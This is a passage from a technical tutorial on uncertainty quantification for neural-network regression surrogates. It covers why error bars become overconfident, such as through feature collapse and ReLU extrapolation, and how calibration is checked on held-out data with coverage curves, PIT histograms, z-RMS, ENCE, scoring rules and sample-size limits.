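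The variances predicted by the individual networks can sometimes make up for a bias the networks share. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty, trained an ensemble on data with almost no noise but made its predictions systematically biased. The predicted noise variance rose to absorb the bias, while the disagreement between the networks stayed low. In the battery example, a variance that fully absorbed the bias would bring the total standard deviation to 0.32 °C, which is about right. But an engineer who read that variance as noise would wrongly conclude that a better model or more data could not help. The variance also absorbs only bias that is present in the data used to fit it, so it does not cover a bias that appears only on estates.

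Monte Carlo dropout estimates uncertainty using only one network. Dropout is a training method that switches off a random selection of units at each step. In 2016, Gal and Ghahramani proposed keeping dropout on after training, repeating each prediction many times, and using the spread of the results as a measure of uncertainty. The repeated predictions come from versions of the same network, so they can share errors, as the members of an ensemble do. *Position* adds that dropout is a form of regularisation, which can bias the predictions.

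A simple case shows what the spread depends on. Suppose that dropout affects only the last layer, that unit k adds c_k to the prediction, and that each unit is off with probability p. Dropout normally scales up the remaining units to keep the average output the same, and the variance of the prediction is then

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_k c_k^2$$

If 100 units each add 0.01 to a prediction of 1, Monte Carlo dropout gives a standard deviation of 0.03 at a dropout rate of p = 0.1 and 0.1 at p = 0.5. The engineer can therefore triple the error bar by changing p, without changing the weights or adding data. The formula does not include the input's distance from the training data, so that distance affects the error bar only if it changes the contributions c_k. In Detlefsen and colleagues' test on more than 130 years of daily temperatures, Monte Carlo dropout severely understated the variance, while a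 deep ensemble came close to the best result.

### Unfamiliar inputs with familiar features

A network's earlier layers turn the input x into a list of numbers, its features φ(x), and the last layer calculates the prediction from these features alone. A typical mean-variance network also calculates the variance from them. If an estate and a fastback have identical features, they therefore get the same prediction and the same error bar, however different their shapes are.

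Feature collapse occurs when a network maps different inputs to identical features. Jimenez and Katzfuss discuss it in *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025). It cannot occur in a network that satisfies the following condition for some positive constants a and b and all inputs x and x′:

$$a\,\lVert x-x'\rVert \;\le\; \lVert \varphi(x)-\varphi(x')\rVert \;\le\; b\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

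The upper limit makes the network smooth by requiring similar inputs to have similar features. The lower limit, which collapse violates, makes the network sensitive by requiring different inputs to have different features.

Ordinary training does not enforce that limit. A network trained to predict a mean can discard any property of the input that does not affect the mean without raising its training error. Jordahn and colleagues illustrate this with an output whose mean depends only on one input, x₁, and whose noise depends only on another, x₂. A network can predict the mean as well as possible without encoding x₂, but a variance function that uses its features then cannot distinguish low-noise inputs from high-noise ones. Unfamiliar inputs can go undetected for the same reason. If roof length barely varies among the training cars, the network may never encode it, and a car with a much longer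 roof will then have features similar to theirs.

*Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) examines an extreme form of this compression, in which the last-layer features of a network that predicts n quantities tend to concentrate in a subspace of only n dimensions. If the network predicts drag alone, the features of the training cars would lie close to a single line, even if each car has hundreds of features. If an estate's features fall away from the line, their distance from it could reveal that the car is unusual. If they fall on the line, they match those of some fastback with the same predicted drag.

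Regression networks are more prone to understating their uncertainty than classifiers, according to Jordahn and colleagues. A classifier's predicted probability must pass through 50% between two classes, so if the network is smooth, its confidence has to remain moderate near that boundary. A mean-variance regression network outputs the mean and variance separately, so the mean can change smoothly from one group of inputs to another while the variance stays close to zero.

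Their molecular experiments give some evidence that the last layer loses information about unfamiliar inputs. They fitted variance functions to features from different depths of the same frozen networks, then compared the variances for familiar molecules with those for molecules from another dataset, Alchemy. A useful variance should usually be larger for the unfamiliar molecules. Chance would give a randomly chosen unfamiliar molecule a larger variance than a randomly chosen familiar one 50% of the time. Averaged over the ten properties, this happened 67% of the time with the last layer's features, 80% with a middle layer's, and 85% with the features from all layers combined. The middle layer did better than the last layer for every property.

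The last layer may still have contained the information, but in a form that a linear function could not extract. Jordahn and colleagues tested this for errors on familiar inputs. When they replaced the linear function with a small neural network, the last layer matched the best middle layer on 10 of their 13 tasks. They found signs that the last layer had discarded the information on only two. The small network's performance also depended heavily on how strongly they penalised its weights, and it failed badly when the penalty was poorly chosen.

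If features have collapsed, a more sophisticated last layer cannot recover the lost distinctions between inputs. A Gaussian process, for example, has error bars that widen with distance from the training data. But as a last layer it would measure distance between features, so an estate car with the same features as a fastback would be at distance zero from it. Some methods change the training so that features preserve distances better. Others, including Jordahn and colleagues' remedy for variance collapse, also use earlier layers.

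### Far from the training data

Many networks are built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region it computes a linear function plus a constant. Multiplying an input by an ever larger factor eventually moves it into a region that it never leaves. From there on, the prediction follows a straight line, whatever the true function does.

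In a mean-variance network, the raw output for the variance also follows a straight line. A final function, commonly softplus, log(1 + e^z), makes it positive. If the line slopes upwards, the variance grows in proportion to α and the standard deviation only in proportion to √α. If it slopes downwards, the variance falls exponentially towards zero, and at a raw output of −10 it is only 0.00005. No training points lie in this region, so the slope is a by-product of fitting data elsewhere. In a simulated example by Detlefsen and colleagues, the predicted mean was almost perfect within the training range and poor outside it, but the predicted variance did not rise outside the range. Their remedy moves the variance towards a fixed value as the input moves away from the data. The engineer has to choose a large enough value, as with the prior standard deviation of a Gaussian process.

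A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each weight. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) studies ReLU networks with a normal distribution over the weights. When an input is scaled by a factor α that takes it far from the data, a small change in a weight alters the slope of the prediction, so the effect on the output grows in proportion to α. The output's standard deviation therefore also grows in proportion to α, and its variance in proportion to α².

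They applied this to classifiers with two classes, for which the confidence depends on roughly this ratio:

$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}$$

Here m is the average output and v is its variance. An ordinary ReLU network has v = 0, so the ratio grows with α and the confidence approaches 100%. In the Bayesian network, the numerator and denominator both grow roughly in proportion to α, so the ratio levels off and the confidence stays below 100%. That confidence can still be far too high for an input unlike anything in the training data.

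*An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), by the same three researchers, attributes the remaining overconfidence to the finite number of ReLU units. Far enough from the data, no further units switch on, so no new source of uncertainty appears. The extension adds a Gaussian process equivalent to infinitely many ReLU units, spaced evenly along each input. For a single input at distance x from the centre of the data, the added variance is τ²x³/3, where τ² is a scale that the engineer must set. This added variance is negligible near the data and doesn't change the network's mean prediction. Because the variance grows like α³, the ratio falls like 1/√α, and the classifier ends up giving every class the same probability.

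Both papers prove their guarantees for classification, where equal probabilities are a natural expression of complete ignorance. A regression model has no such limit, because the true value can be arbitrarily far from the prediction. What matters is whether the error bar grows as fast as the error:

| Model far from its data | Stated standard deviation | Error ÷ stated deviation if the error grows like α | Error ÷ stated deviation if the error grows like α² |
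|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process with a squared-exponential or Matérn kernel | constant | grows like α | grows like α² |
| Mean-variance ReLU network, variance sloping upwards | grows like √α | grows like √α | grows like α^1.5 |
| Bayesian ReLU network, finitely many units | grows like α | constant | grows like α |
| Bayesian ReLU network with the infinite extension | grows like α^1.5 | falls like 1/√α | grows like √α |

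The error can grow like α when the true function levels off while the network continues along a sloping line. With finitely many units, the standardised residual then settles at a constant that need not be near 1. If the error grows by 0.5 per unit of distance and the standard deviation by 0.1, the residual approaches 5, so the prediction remains about five standard deviations off however far the engineer extrapolates. With the infinite extension, the error bar would eventually become wide enough, but at greater distances it would be far too wide.

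An error that grows like α² is also realistic. The drag force on a car increases roughly with the square of its speed, so if a network extends a straight line to much higher speeds, its error grows at about that rate. Even the infinite extension then eventually becomes overconfident, though more slowly. Going a hundred times further out multiplies its standardised residual by 10, compared with 100 for the finite network.

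These growth rates describe the limit far from the data, but engineers mostly use surrogates at moderate distances, where the constants matter more than the powers. Because the cubic term is small near the data, the extension paper also applies it to the features inside the network. In the paper's image-classification experiments, choosing the scale τ² with ordinary validation data tended to leave the classifier overconfident on unusual inputs, and adding artificial noise images to the tuning data helped. The paper contains no comparable test for regression.

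### Drift towards a constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that networks are often cautious on unfamiliar inputs, at least when the input has many dimensions, as an image does. The mechanisms described so far, by contrast, suggest that networks should often be confidently wrong on such inputs. As inputs became less like the training data, predictions drifted towards a constant close to the best answer a model could give without using the input. For a mean-variance network, that answer is the average of the training outputs, with a variance equal to their overall variance. This is usually much larger than the variance predicted for a familiar input, so the error bars widen.

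They tested this on eight datasets of images and text. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training set. The more easily the classifier told them apart, the closer the neural networks' predictions generally were to the constant. Only two of the datasets involve regression. One contains skin images from patients in different countries. In the other, a network predicted age from photographs of faces that the researchers had blurred to varying degrees.

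Kang and colleagues explain why predictions drift toward a constant as inputs become less familiar. After training, each layer's weights respond mainly to the few directions that the features of training inputs occupy. The features of unfamiliar inputs align less well with these directions, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer. The output then depends on the biases, which are constants that each layer adds regardless of the input. In the networks they examined, these constants together produced nearly the best answer possible without seeing the input. They observed the shrinking signal in image classifiers of several sizes, but their mathematical analysis covers only a simplified type of ReLU network with two classes.

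Predictions do not always drift toward the constant. An attacker can alter an image so that its features grow instead of shrinking, and in a test on handwritten digits, such images pushed the predictions away from the constant. The same happened without an attacker when the researchers added random bright and dark pixels to the photographs of faces, which raised the predicted ages. They suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles, so the noisy photographs, though unfamiliar, contained a lot of what it had learned to respond to.

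The result is compatible with the straight-line behaviour of ReLU networks. Multiplying an input by a huge factor makes the features larger, whereas blurring or rotating an image can make them smaller. Which case applies depends on how the new inputs differ from the training data. A surrogate with five design parameters, one of them far beyond its training range, is more like the first case. Kang and colleagues also restricted their claim to inputs with many dimensions.

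The constant prediction works well when an unusual input still has an ordinary true value. Blurring a photograph does not change the person's age, so the ages in the blurred test set have the same distribution as those in the training set, and predicting the average age with a wide error bar is well calibrated. A corrupted mesh file of a normal fastback car would be a similar case for a drag surrogate.

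An estate is different because its drag may lie outside the usual range. A network whose prediction has reached the constant gives the estate much the same interval as a Gaussian process does far from its data. In the earlier fastback example, that interval ended just under 0.300, so an estate with a true drag coefficient of 0.32 would wrongly pass a limit of 0.300.

Whether the drift leads to a safe decision also depends on what the network is trained to predict. Kang and colleagues compared two image classifiers that could earn 1 point for a correct answer, lose 4 for a wrong one, or score nothing by abstaining. One network predicted the points for each option. As the images became stranger, its predictions drifted towards about −3.5 for naming any of the ten classes and 0 for abstaining, so it abstained more often. The other was an ordinary classifier, whose training never included abstention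 as a correct answer, and it almost never abstained. A regression network trained only on squared error resembles the ordinary classifier. It drifts towards the average output and gives no error bar, so its prediction for an estate car looks like one for a typical fastback.

The drift can even narrow error bars that are based on disagreement between predictions. If all the networks in an ensemble drift to the same average, the spread between their predictions shrinks, and only the variance that each network predicts can reveal the problem. Monte Carlo dropout has the same weakness, because its spread depends on the size of the contributions c_k, which shrink along with the features. An engineer who used only disagreement could then get the narrowest error bars for the least familiar cars.

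## Statistical checks on held-out data

An engineer can check whether a model's error bars are too narrow by comparing them with the model's errors on held-out data. There are several ways to do this, and a model can pass one check and fail another.

### The coverage curve

A coverage curve shows coverage at every level instead of only at 95%. For each probability p, the engineer takes the central interval that should contain the true value with that probability, and calculates the share of the n held-out cases in which it does:

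$$\hat{c}(p) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\{y_i \in I_p(x_i)\}$$

Here I_p(x_i) is the interval for case i, and the indicator **1** equals 1 if the true value lies inside it and 0 otherwise. Plotting ĉ(p) against p gives a diagonal line for a calibrated model, apart from random variation, and a curve below the diagonal for an overconfident one. If the errors are normally distributed with twice the stated σ, the 50% intervals contain 26% of the true values, the 90% intervals 59% and the 99% intervals 80%.

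Engineers often reduce the curve to its average distance from the diagonal. That average gives the middle of the curve as much weight as the ends, although safety usually depends on the ends. For example, the rescaled networks of Jordahn and colleagues had about the right coverage at 95%, but their 99% intervals missed twice as many values as intended. The curve also doesn't show how far outside the interval a missed value lies, or on which side.

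### The probability integral transform

The probability integral transform, or PIT, is the probability that the model gave to values no higher than the true one:

$$u_i = F_i(y_i)$$

where F_i is the cumulative distribution function of the prediction for case i. If a surrogate predicts a drag coefficient of 0.295 with σ = 0.002 and the true value is 0.297, the PIT is 0.84, because a normal distribution has 84% of its probability below one standard deviation above the mean. For a calibrated model, the PIT values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their histogram is flat. Other shapes point to particular faults:

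- A U shape means that the error bars are too narrow, so too many true values fall in the tails. If σ is half of what it should be, the lowest and highest tenths of the histogram each contain 26% of the cases instead of 10%.
- A hump in the middle means that the error bars are too wide.
- A slope means that the predictions are biased. If the histogram rises to the right, the true values tend to be higher than predicted.

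A coverage check can miss bias. Suppose the true drag exceeds the prediction by 0.8σ on average, with a standard deviation of 0.6σ. The 95% intervals then contain 97% of the true values, which looks cautious. But nearly all the values outside the intervals are above them, and the drag is more than 1.645σ above the prediction 8% of the time, rather than the 5% the model implies. The PIT histogram would slope clearly upwards.

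A flat histogram does not prove that the error bars are informative. Levi, Gispan and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks*, give an example in which every true value comes from a standard normal distribution and the model picks the width of its forecast at random. The forecast is a Cauchy distribution centred on zero, and its scale is the absolute value of a second, independent standard normal number. Its 50% interval contains the true value whenever that value is closer to zero than the second number, which by symmetry happens half the time. Intervals at every other level also have exactly the right coverage. The histogram and the coverage curve are therefore perfect, although the widths contain no information about the errors.

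### Standardised residuals

For n held-out cases, the z-RMS (about 1 for a calibrated model) is

$$\text{z-RMS} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{y_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2}$$

Unlike coverage, the z-RMS depends on how large the misses are. If 100 cases all have standardised residuals of size 1, increasing one residual to 10 changes coverage by a single case but raises the z-RMS from 1 to 1.41. The z-RMS is therefore a good check for rare large errors, but one faulty simulation in the test set can dominate the result.

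Physicists call standardised residuals "pulls" and check their mean as well as their spread, as Haußmann and colleagues describe. The z-RMS alone would not reveal the bias in the surrogate above, because its pulls have a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.6, which give a z-RMS of exactly 1.

A simpler check compares the average stated variance with the average squared error. Pernot (2023), in *Properties of the ENCE and other MAD-based calibration metrics*, prefers standardised residuals because pairing each error with its own error bar makes faults less likely to cancel by accident. Faults can still cancel if some error bars are too wide and others too narrow.

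### Expected normalised calibration error

Levi and colleagues proposed a check that looks for such cancellation. The engineer sorts the held-out cases by stated σ, divides them into B bins of equal size, and compares two numbers in each bin. The root mean variance, RMV, is the typical stated standard deviation, and the root mean squared error, RMSE, is the typical actual error. The expected normalised calibration error, or ENCE, is the average relative difference:

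$$\text{ENCE} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B}\frac{|\text{RMV}(j)-\text{RMSE}(j)|}{\text{RMV}(j)}$$

An ENCE of 20% means that the stated σ is off by an average of a fifth across the bins. ENCE uses absolute errors, so it doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, and the engineer should also plot RMSE against RMV. Points above the diagonal indicate overconfidence. If designs with narrow error bars skip a further simulation, the left end of the plot matters most, because nobody will check those predictions.

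As Levi and colleagues point out, a model that gives the same error bar σ for every input has an ENCE of zero if that σ matches its overall error. They therefore also report how much σ varies between inputs.

### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule assigns a number to a predictive distribution based on the true value. It is proper if predicting the true distribution gives the best expected score. Two proper scoring rules are common in regression, and lower is better for both. One is the log score, which is the negative logarithm of the predicted probability density at the true value. For a normal distribution, it equals the training loss of a mean-variance network plus ½ log(2π).

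The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, is the squared distance between the predicted cumulative distribution and a step at the true value:

$$\text{CRPS}(F,y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(t)-\mathbf{1}\{t\ge y\}\big)^2\,dt$$

For a normal distribution with z = (y − μ)/σ, the integral equals σ[z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π], where φ and Φ are the standard normal density and cumulative distribution function. The CRPS has the same unit as the prediction and reduces to the absolute error when the prediction is a single value with no uncertainty.

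Both scores combine calibration with accuracy, so a good score does not show that a model is calibrated. Surrogate A from the first section was accurate but overconfident, yet it has better (lower) expected scores than B, which was calibrated but inaccurate. The expected log score is −3.30 for A and −2.49 for B, and the expected CRPS is 0.0024 for A and 0.0113 for B.

The two scores also react very differently to overconfidence. For normally distributed errors centred on zero, the expected scores worsen by these amounts when σ is wrong:

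| Stated σ ÷ correct σ | Increase in log score | Increase in CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 8% |
| 2 | 0.32 | 16% |
| close to 0 | no limit | 41% |

The log score penalizes halving the predicted standard deviation more than doubling it, but the CRPS penalizes halving only half as much as doubling. An engineer who worries mainly about error bars that are too narrow should therefore not choose between models on the CRPS alone.

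Small errors in σ barely change either score. This probably explains a result in *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration* (Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues, 2025), which tested calibration measures on simulated predictions with deliberate errors. Shrinking every σ by 10% generally changed the scoring-rule values by less than 3%, the study's threshold for detection, while measures based on coverage or bins nearly always detected the change.

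### Ranking the errors

Sometimes an engineer only needs to know which predictions to trust least. Spearman's rank correlation measures whether larger stated uncertainties go with larger errors. The engineer ranks the cases once by σ and once by absolute error, and takes the difference d_i between the two ranks of each case. Without ties, the correlation is

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

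The rank correlation between σ and the size of the error is 1 if the two rankings agree completely, near 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. Multiplying every σ by the same factor does not change the rankings, so this check cannot detect general overconfidence. Even a perfectly calibrated model will not reach 1, because σ describes only the typical size of an error. If two normal predictions have correct σs and one σ is three times the other, the prediction with the larger σ will still have the smaller error about 20% of the time.

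A sparsification curve, also called a confidence curve, expresses the same idea in terms of a decision. Wager, Moustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Modelling magnetic material properties with uncertainty-aware neural networks*, build it in four steps:

1. Rank the test cases by stated uncertainty.
2. Remove the most uncertain case.
3. Calculate the average error of the cases that remain, and repeat until one is left.
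4. Plot this error against the share of cases removed.

The curve should fall. Wager and colleagues compare it with an ideal curve made by removing the cases with the largest actual errors first, but no model can be expected to match that. A fairer comparison is the curve the model would produce if its stated distributions were correct. The engineer can simulate this curve by drawing errors from those distributions.

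### One dataset, three verdicts

Suppose three surrogates predict the drag coefficients of the same ten cars. Their predictions are identical, and they differ only in their predicted standard deviations, σ. The table gives errors and standard deviations in thousandths, and the errors come in pairs of opposite sign to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Cars | Errors | σ, Constant | σ, Narrow | σ, Reversed |
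|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | +1, −1 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 8 |
| 3 and 4 | +2, −2 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 7 |
| 5 and 6 | +3, −3 | 4.5 | 2 | 6 |
| 7 and 8 | +5, −5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 9 and 10 | +8, −8 | 4.5 | 3 | 4.5 |

Assuming normal predictive distributions, the checks give these results:

| Check | Constant | Narrow | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars inside their 50% interval | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Cars inside their 90% interval | 8 | 4 | 8 |
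| Cars inside their 95% interval | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| PIT histogram, five columns | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 5, 0, 0, 0, 5 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| z-RMS | 1.01 | 1.96 | 0.95 |
| ENCE, cars with equal σ in one bin | 1% | 90% | 57% |
| Average log score | 2.93 | 3.32 | 3.16 |
| Average CRPS | 2.60 | 2.79 | 2.88 |
| Rank correlation | undefined | 1 | −1 |
| Average absolute error without the four most uncertain cars | 3.8 (any four) | 2.0 | 5.3 |

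Constant and Reversed have equally good coverage and perfectly flat PIT histograms. But Reversed has its widest error bars on its best predictions, so an engineer with time to simulate four of the cars would pick the four with the smallest errors. The average error on the other six would be 5.3. The ENCE and the two ranking checks detect this problem.

The log score and the CRPS rank Narrow and Reversed in opposite orders. Narrow fails every coverage check but ranks the errors perfectly. It is also easy to correct, since doubling its σ would lower its log score to 2.57 and its CRPS to 2.35, the best of the three. No single factor can correct Reversed.

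Similar conflicts occur with real models. Wager and colleagues predicted the Curie temperature, above which a material loses its permanent magnetism, with three kinds of model. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, had a typical error of 125 K but a typical stated uncertainty of only 45 K, and its coverage curve was on average 25 percentage points from the diagonal. The average distance was 4 points for the best-calibrated model, a neural network with Monte Carlo dropout. Yet the random forest had the steepest confidence curve of the three, which surprised the researchers. This can happen because the confidence curve uses the stated uncertainties only to rank predictions, so their scale does not affect it.

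*A Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification Techniques in Deep Learning* (Bench, Pfeffer and colleagues, 2025) estimated blood pressure from the optical pulse signal that smartwatches record. For systolic pressure on one version of the task, Monte Carlo dropout gave the larger of the two networks its lowest CRPS, 5.99 mmHg, and the most accurate predictions. But its 68% intervals contained about 74% of the true values, and its ENCE was 6.2%. Quantile regression, which predicts the ends of an interval directly, had a lower ENCE of 2.7% after rescaling, but a higher CRPS of 6.71 mmHg.

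With so many measures to choose from, a developer can pick one that makes the model look good. Wibbeke and colleagues applied four correction methods to deep ensembles on 16 real datasets. For nearly every combination of method and dataset, at least one measure improved and another worsened. They recommend the ENCE, which was among the most reliable at detecting the faults they had introduced. That makes it a reasonable choice for finding faults, but not a neutral way to compare models, because on ten noise-free synthetic datasets it tended to rank them in the opposite order to most other measures.

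The coverage width-based criterion, their other strong performer, has a more serious flaw for safety. It multiplies the average interval width by a penalty that grows when coverage falls short, so zero-width intervals get a perfect score of zero even if they never contain the true value.

### What an average can hide

A surrogate can have correct overall coverage but poor coverage on estates, as in the first section, and its z-RMS can still be close to the ideal value of 1. Suppose its 95% intervals contain 98% of the true values for nine tenths of the test cars and 68% for the remaining tenth. Overall coverage is then 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 68% = 95%. If the errors are normally distributed and centred on zero, the z-RMS is 0.84 in the large group, 1.97 in the small one and 1.01 overall.

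Whether a model is calibrated therefore depends on which cases the engineer averages over. Gneiting and Resin (2022), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, arrange the main definitions in a hierarchy:

- Marginal calibration requires the average of all predictive distributions to match the overall distribution of true values. If the forecasts give an average probability of 10% to a drag above 0.32, then 10% of cars should exceed it. (Many papers use "marginal coverage" for something else, the average coverage over all inputs.)
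- Probabilistic calibration requires a flat PIT histogram. Neither this nor marginal calibration implies the other.
- Threshold calibration looks at all cases with the same stated probability of staying below a limit, and requires that share of them to do so. It implies marginal calibration.
- Auto-calibration looks at all cases with the same complete predictive distribution, and requires their true values to follow it. It implies all the others.

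Gneiting and Resin show with an example that a forecaster can satisfy both of the weaker definitions and still be wrong every time. Imagine that drag is either low, medium or high, and that the forecaster issues each of three forecasts equally often:

| Stated chance of low, medium, high | Actual frequency |
|---|---|
| 50%, 25%, 25% | 50%, 10%, 40% |
| 25%, 50%, 25% | 10%, 80%, 10% |
| 25%, 25%, 50% | 40%, 10%, 50% |

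The forecasts pass the checks on averages and the PIT. They also pass if an engineer collects all the cars with a stated 25% risk of high drag, because a quarter of them do have high drag. But the risk is 40% for half of those cars and 10% for the other half. An engineer can detect this only by comparing cars with the same complete forecast. A network rarely predicts the same distribution twice, so engineers have to group similar forecasts, as the ENCE does with σ.

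A forecast can be auto-calibrated without being useful. For example, the climatological forecaster from the first section, who issues the same long-run distribution every time, is auto-calibrated.

Auto-calibration also does not guarantee correct coverage in subgroups. Gneiting and Resin deliberately based their hierarchy on forecasts and outcomes, not inputs, so it treats a fastback and an estate as the same case if a surrogate issues the same forecast for both. To check subgroups, the engineer has to divide the test set by a property of the input, such as body shape, and measure coverage in each part. Pernot calls calibration across levels of stated uncertainty "consistency" and calibration across inputs "adaptivity".

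The groups must not depend on the true value, because even a perfect forecaster would then seem to fail. Suppose that each case's outcome has a variance of 1 around a mean drawn from a standard normal distribution, and that the forecaster knows each case's mean. Among cases with an outcome of 3, about two standard deviations above the overall average, the 95% intervals contain the outcome only 74% of the time. An outcome that extreme usually combines a high mean with an upward deviation, which the forecaster could not have predicted. Bench and colleagues, who also trained classifiers to detect an irregular heartbeat, found that the stated probabilities were less reliable for each true diagnosis separately than for all patients together. For the same reason, part of that gap would appear even with a perfect classifier.

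### Calibration for a single input

Checking calibration within smaller subgroups comes closer to testing the individual case, which is often what matters. A clinician may base a diagnosis on one or a few measurements, according to *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* (Harris, Bench and colleagues, 2026), which is written for makers and users of medical sensors. But no finite test set can show that a model is calibrated at every input.

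To see why, suppose that each car in the test set appears once and that the results agree perfectly with the stated distributions. There are two possible explanations:

1. The drag of each shape is random, and follows the distribution that the model states for it.
2. The drag of each shape is fixed, and the fixed values happen to be scattered from shape to shape in the way that the stated distributions imply.

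Under the first explanation, each 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing a new measurement of that car's drag. Under the second, the chance is either 0% or 100%. The test data would look the same in both cases, so no calculation on them can distinguish between the two. Repeated measurements of one car could, but only for that car, and there are infinitely many possible shapes.

For a deterministic simulator, the second explanation is correct. Repeated runs at a single shape give the same output, so a given 95% interval either always contains that output or never does. The 95% therefore has to refer to a group of shapes, and the engineer must decide which group is relevant. To say anything about a shape outside the test set, the engineer also has to assume that similar shapes have similar errors.

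### How many test cases are enough

Coverage is a proportion, so its standard error for n independent cases is

$$\sqrt{\frac{c(1-c)}{n}}$$

where c is the true coverage. With 100 cases and a true coverage of 95%, this is 2.2 percentage points. An engineer who rejects a model after 10 or more misses in 100 would wrongly reject a calibrated one about 3% of the time. But the same rule would catch a model with 90% coverage, and so twice the intended number of misses, only 55% of the time.

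Binned measures need even more data. The ENCE averages absolute differences, so chance makes it positive even for a perfectly calibrated model. Pernot found that for a well-calibrated model it grows with the square root of the number of bins. With normally distributed errors and a constant σ, it is approximately √(B/(πn)) for n cases in B bins. This gives 5% for 5,000 cases in 36 bins, in line with Pernot's simulation, and 18% for 100 cases in 10 bins. An ENCE is therefore hard to interpret without the number of cases and bins, and two models are comparable only if the engineer used the same bins for both.

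Pernot solves this by calculating the ENCE for several numbers of bins, plotting it against √B and extending the line back to zero. For a calibrated model, the confidence interval for that intercept should include zero. In one published dataset of 13,885 molecular energies, the ENCE was about 5% with 15 bins, while the intercept was about 2%, small but clearly above zero. *Stratification of uncertainties recalibrated by isotonic regression* (2023) recommends at least 30 cases per bin, while Wibbeke and colleagues suggest about 100, or 500 to 1,000 cases in total for a typical check with 10 bins.

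For rare failures, the numbers become much larger. Suppose that a failure means a true value above a safety limit that the model had called safe, and that the failure rate is r. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for r gives approximately

$$r \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Under the rule of three, an engineer who sees no failures in n trials can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Supporting a rate below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials with no failures, or about 47,000 with one. The whole DrivAerStar dataset, with 12,000 simulated cars, could at best support a rate below 1 in 4,000, and only if the engineer used none of it for training.

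| Independent test cases | Standard error of coverage near 95% | ENCE of a perfect model, 10 bins | Upper bound on failure rate after no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.2 points | 18% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.7 points | 6% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.2 points | 2% | 0.03% |
| 30,000 | 0.1 points | 1% | 0.01% |

A surrogate model can easily produce a risk estimate of 1 in 10,000, since a normal distribution assigns that probability to values more than 3.7σ above the mean. A few hundred test cases provide no direct evidence for such a low figure. The estimate depends on the assumption that the errors remain normally distributed far into the tail.

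All these calculations assume independent cases, and many test sets contain far fewer of those than their size suggests. In one version of the blood-pressure task, Bench and colleagues tested their models on 57,600 ten-second recordings from only 144 patients, or 400 per patient on average. If the recordings were independent, the standard error of coverage near 95% would be 0.09 percentage points. If all the recordings from a patient succeeded or failed together, it would be 1.8 points, 20 times as large. The truth lies in between, and depends on the correlation ρ between recordings from the same patient. With m recordings per patient, the effective number of cases is

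$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Even with a correlation of 0.1, the 57,600 recordings carry only about as much information as 1,400 independent ones. The same problem arises when a surrogate model predicts pressure at thousands of points on each car, because errors at neighbouring points tend to be similar.

Correlation also matters when engineers divide the data into training and test sets. If both sets contain recordings from the same patient, the test partly measures how closely the model has fitted that patient's data. With a deep ensemble of the smaller network, the average error in systolic pressure was 10.3 mmHg when the test patients also appeared in training, and 12.4 mmHg when they did not. The second figure is the relevant one for a device sold to new patients.

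### Checks before deployment

The checks below start with faults that would make later results misleading. The engineer should choose the measures, subgroups and pass marks before looking at the test results, since testing 20 subgroups at the 5% level produces one false alarm on average.

1. Keep whole cars, patients or machines out of training, and use different data to correct the model and to test it. Then compare the test inputs with those expected in use. This reveals leakage between the datasets, and a test set that does not represent the intended use.
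2. Calculate the mean of the standardised residuals and plot the PIT histogram. A mean far from zero or a sloping histogram reveals biased predictions.
3. Calculate the z-RMS and inspect the largest residuals one by one. A value well above 1 reveals error bars that are too narrow overall, or a few extreme errors.
4. Measure coverage at the levels that the decision will use, with confidence intervals that allow for correlated cases. If only high values are dangerous, count the misses on that side alone. This reveals tails that are heavier than the model assumes.
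5. Plot actual error against stated σ in bins, and use the ENCE as a summary. Points above the diagonal on the left reveal overconfidence among the predictions that the model presents as most certain.
6. Measure coverage in each subgroup that matters for safety, and give the number of cases alongside it. This reveals failures that cancel out in the average.
7. Draw the sparsification curve if people will use the error bars to choose which cases to check. A flat or rising curve reveals error bars that cannot guide that choice.
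8. Compare the remaining candidate models by log score, and by CRPS if a few outliers dominate the log score. This reveals models that pass the earlier checks only because their predictions are vague.
9. Count the independent trials and apply the rule of three to the failure rate that the application can tolerate. This reveals a safety claim that the test set is too small to support.

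## What recalibration, conformal intervals and novelty alarms can guarantee

Engineers can use a model's errors on held-out data to correct its miscalibrated error bars without retraining it. The strength of the guarantee depends on how closely new inputs resemble the held-out data.

### One scale factor

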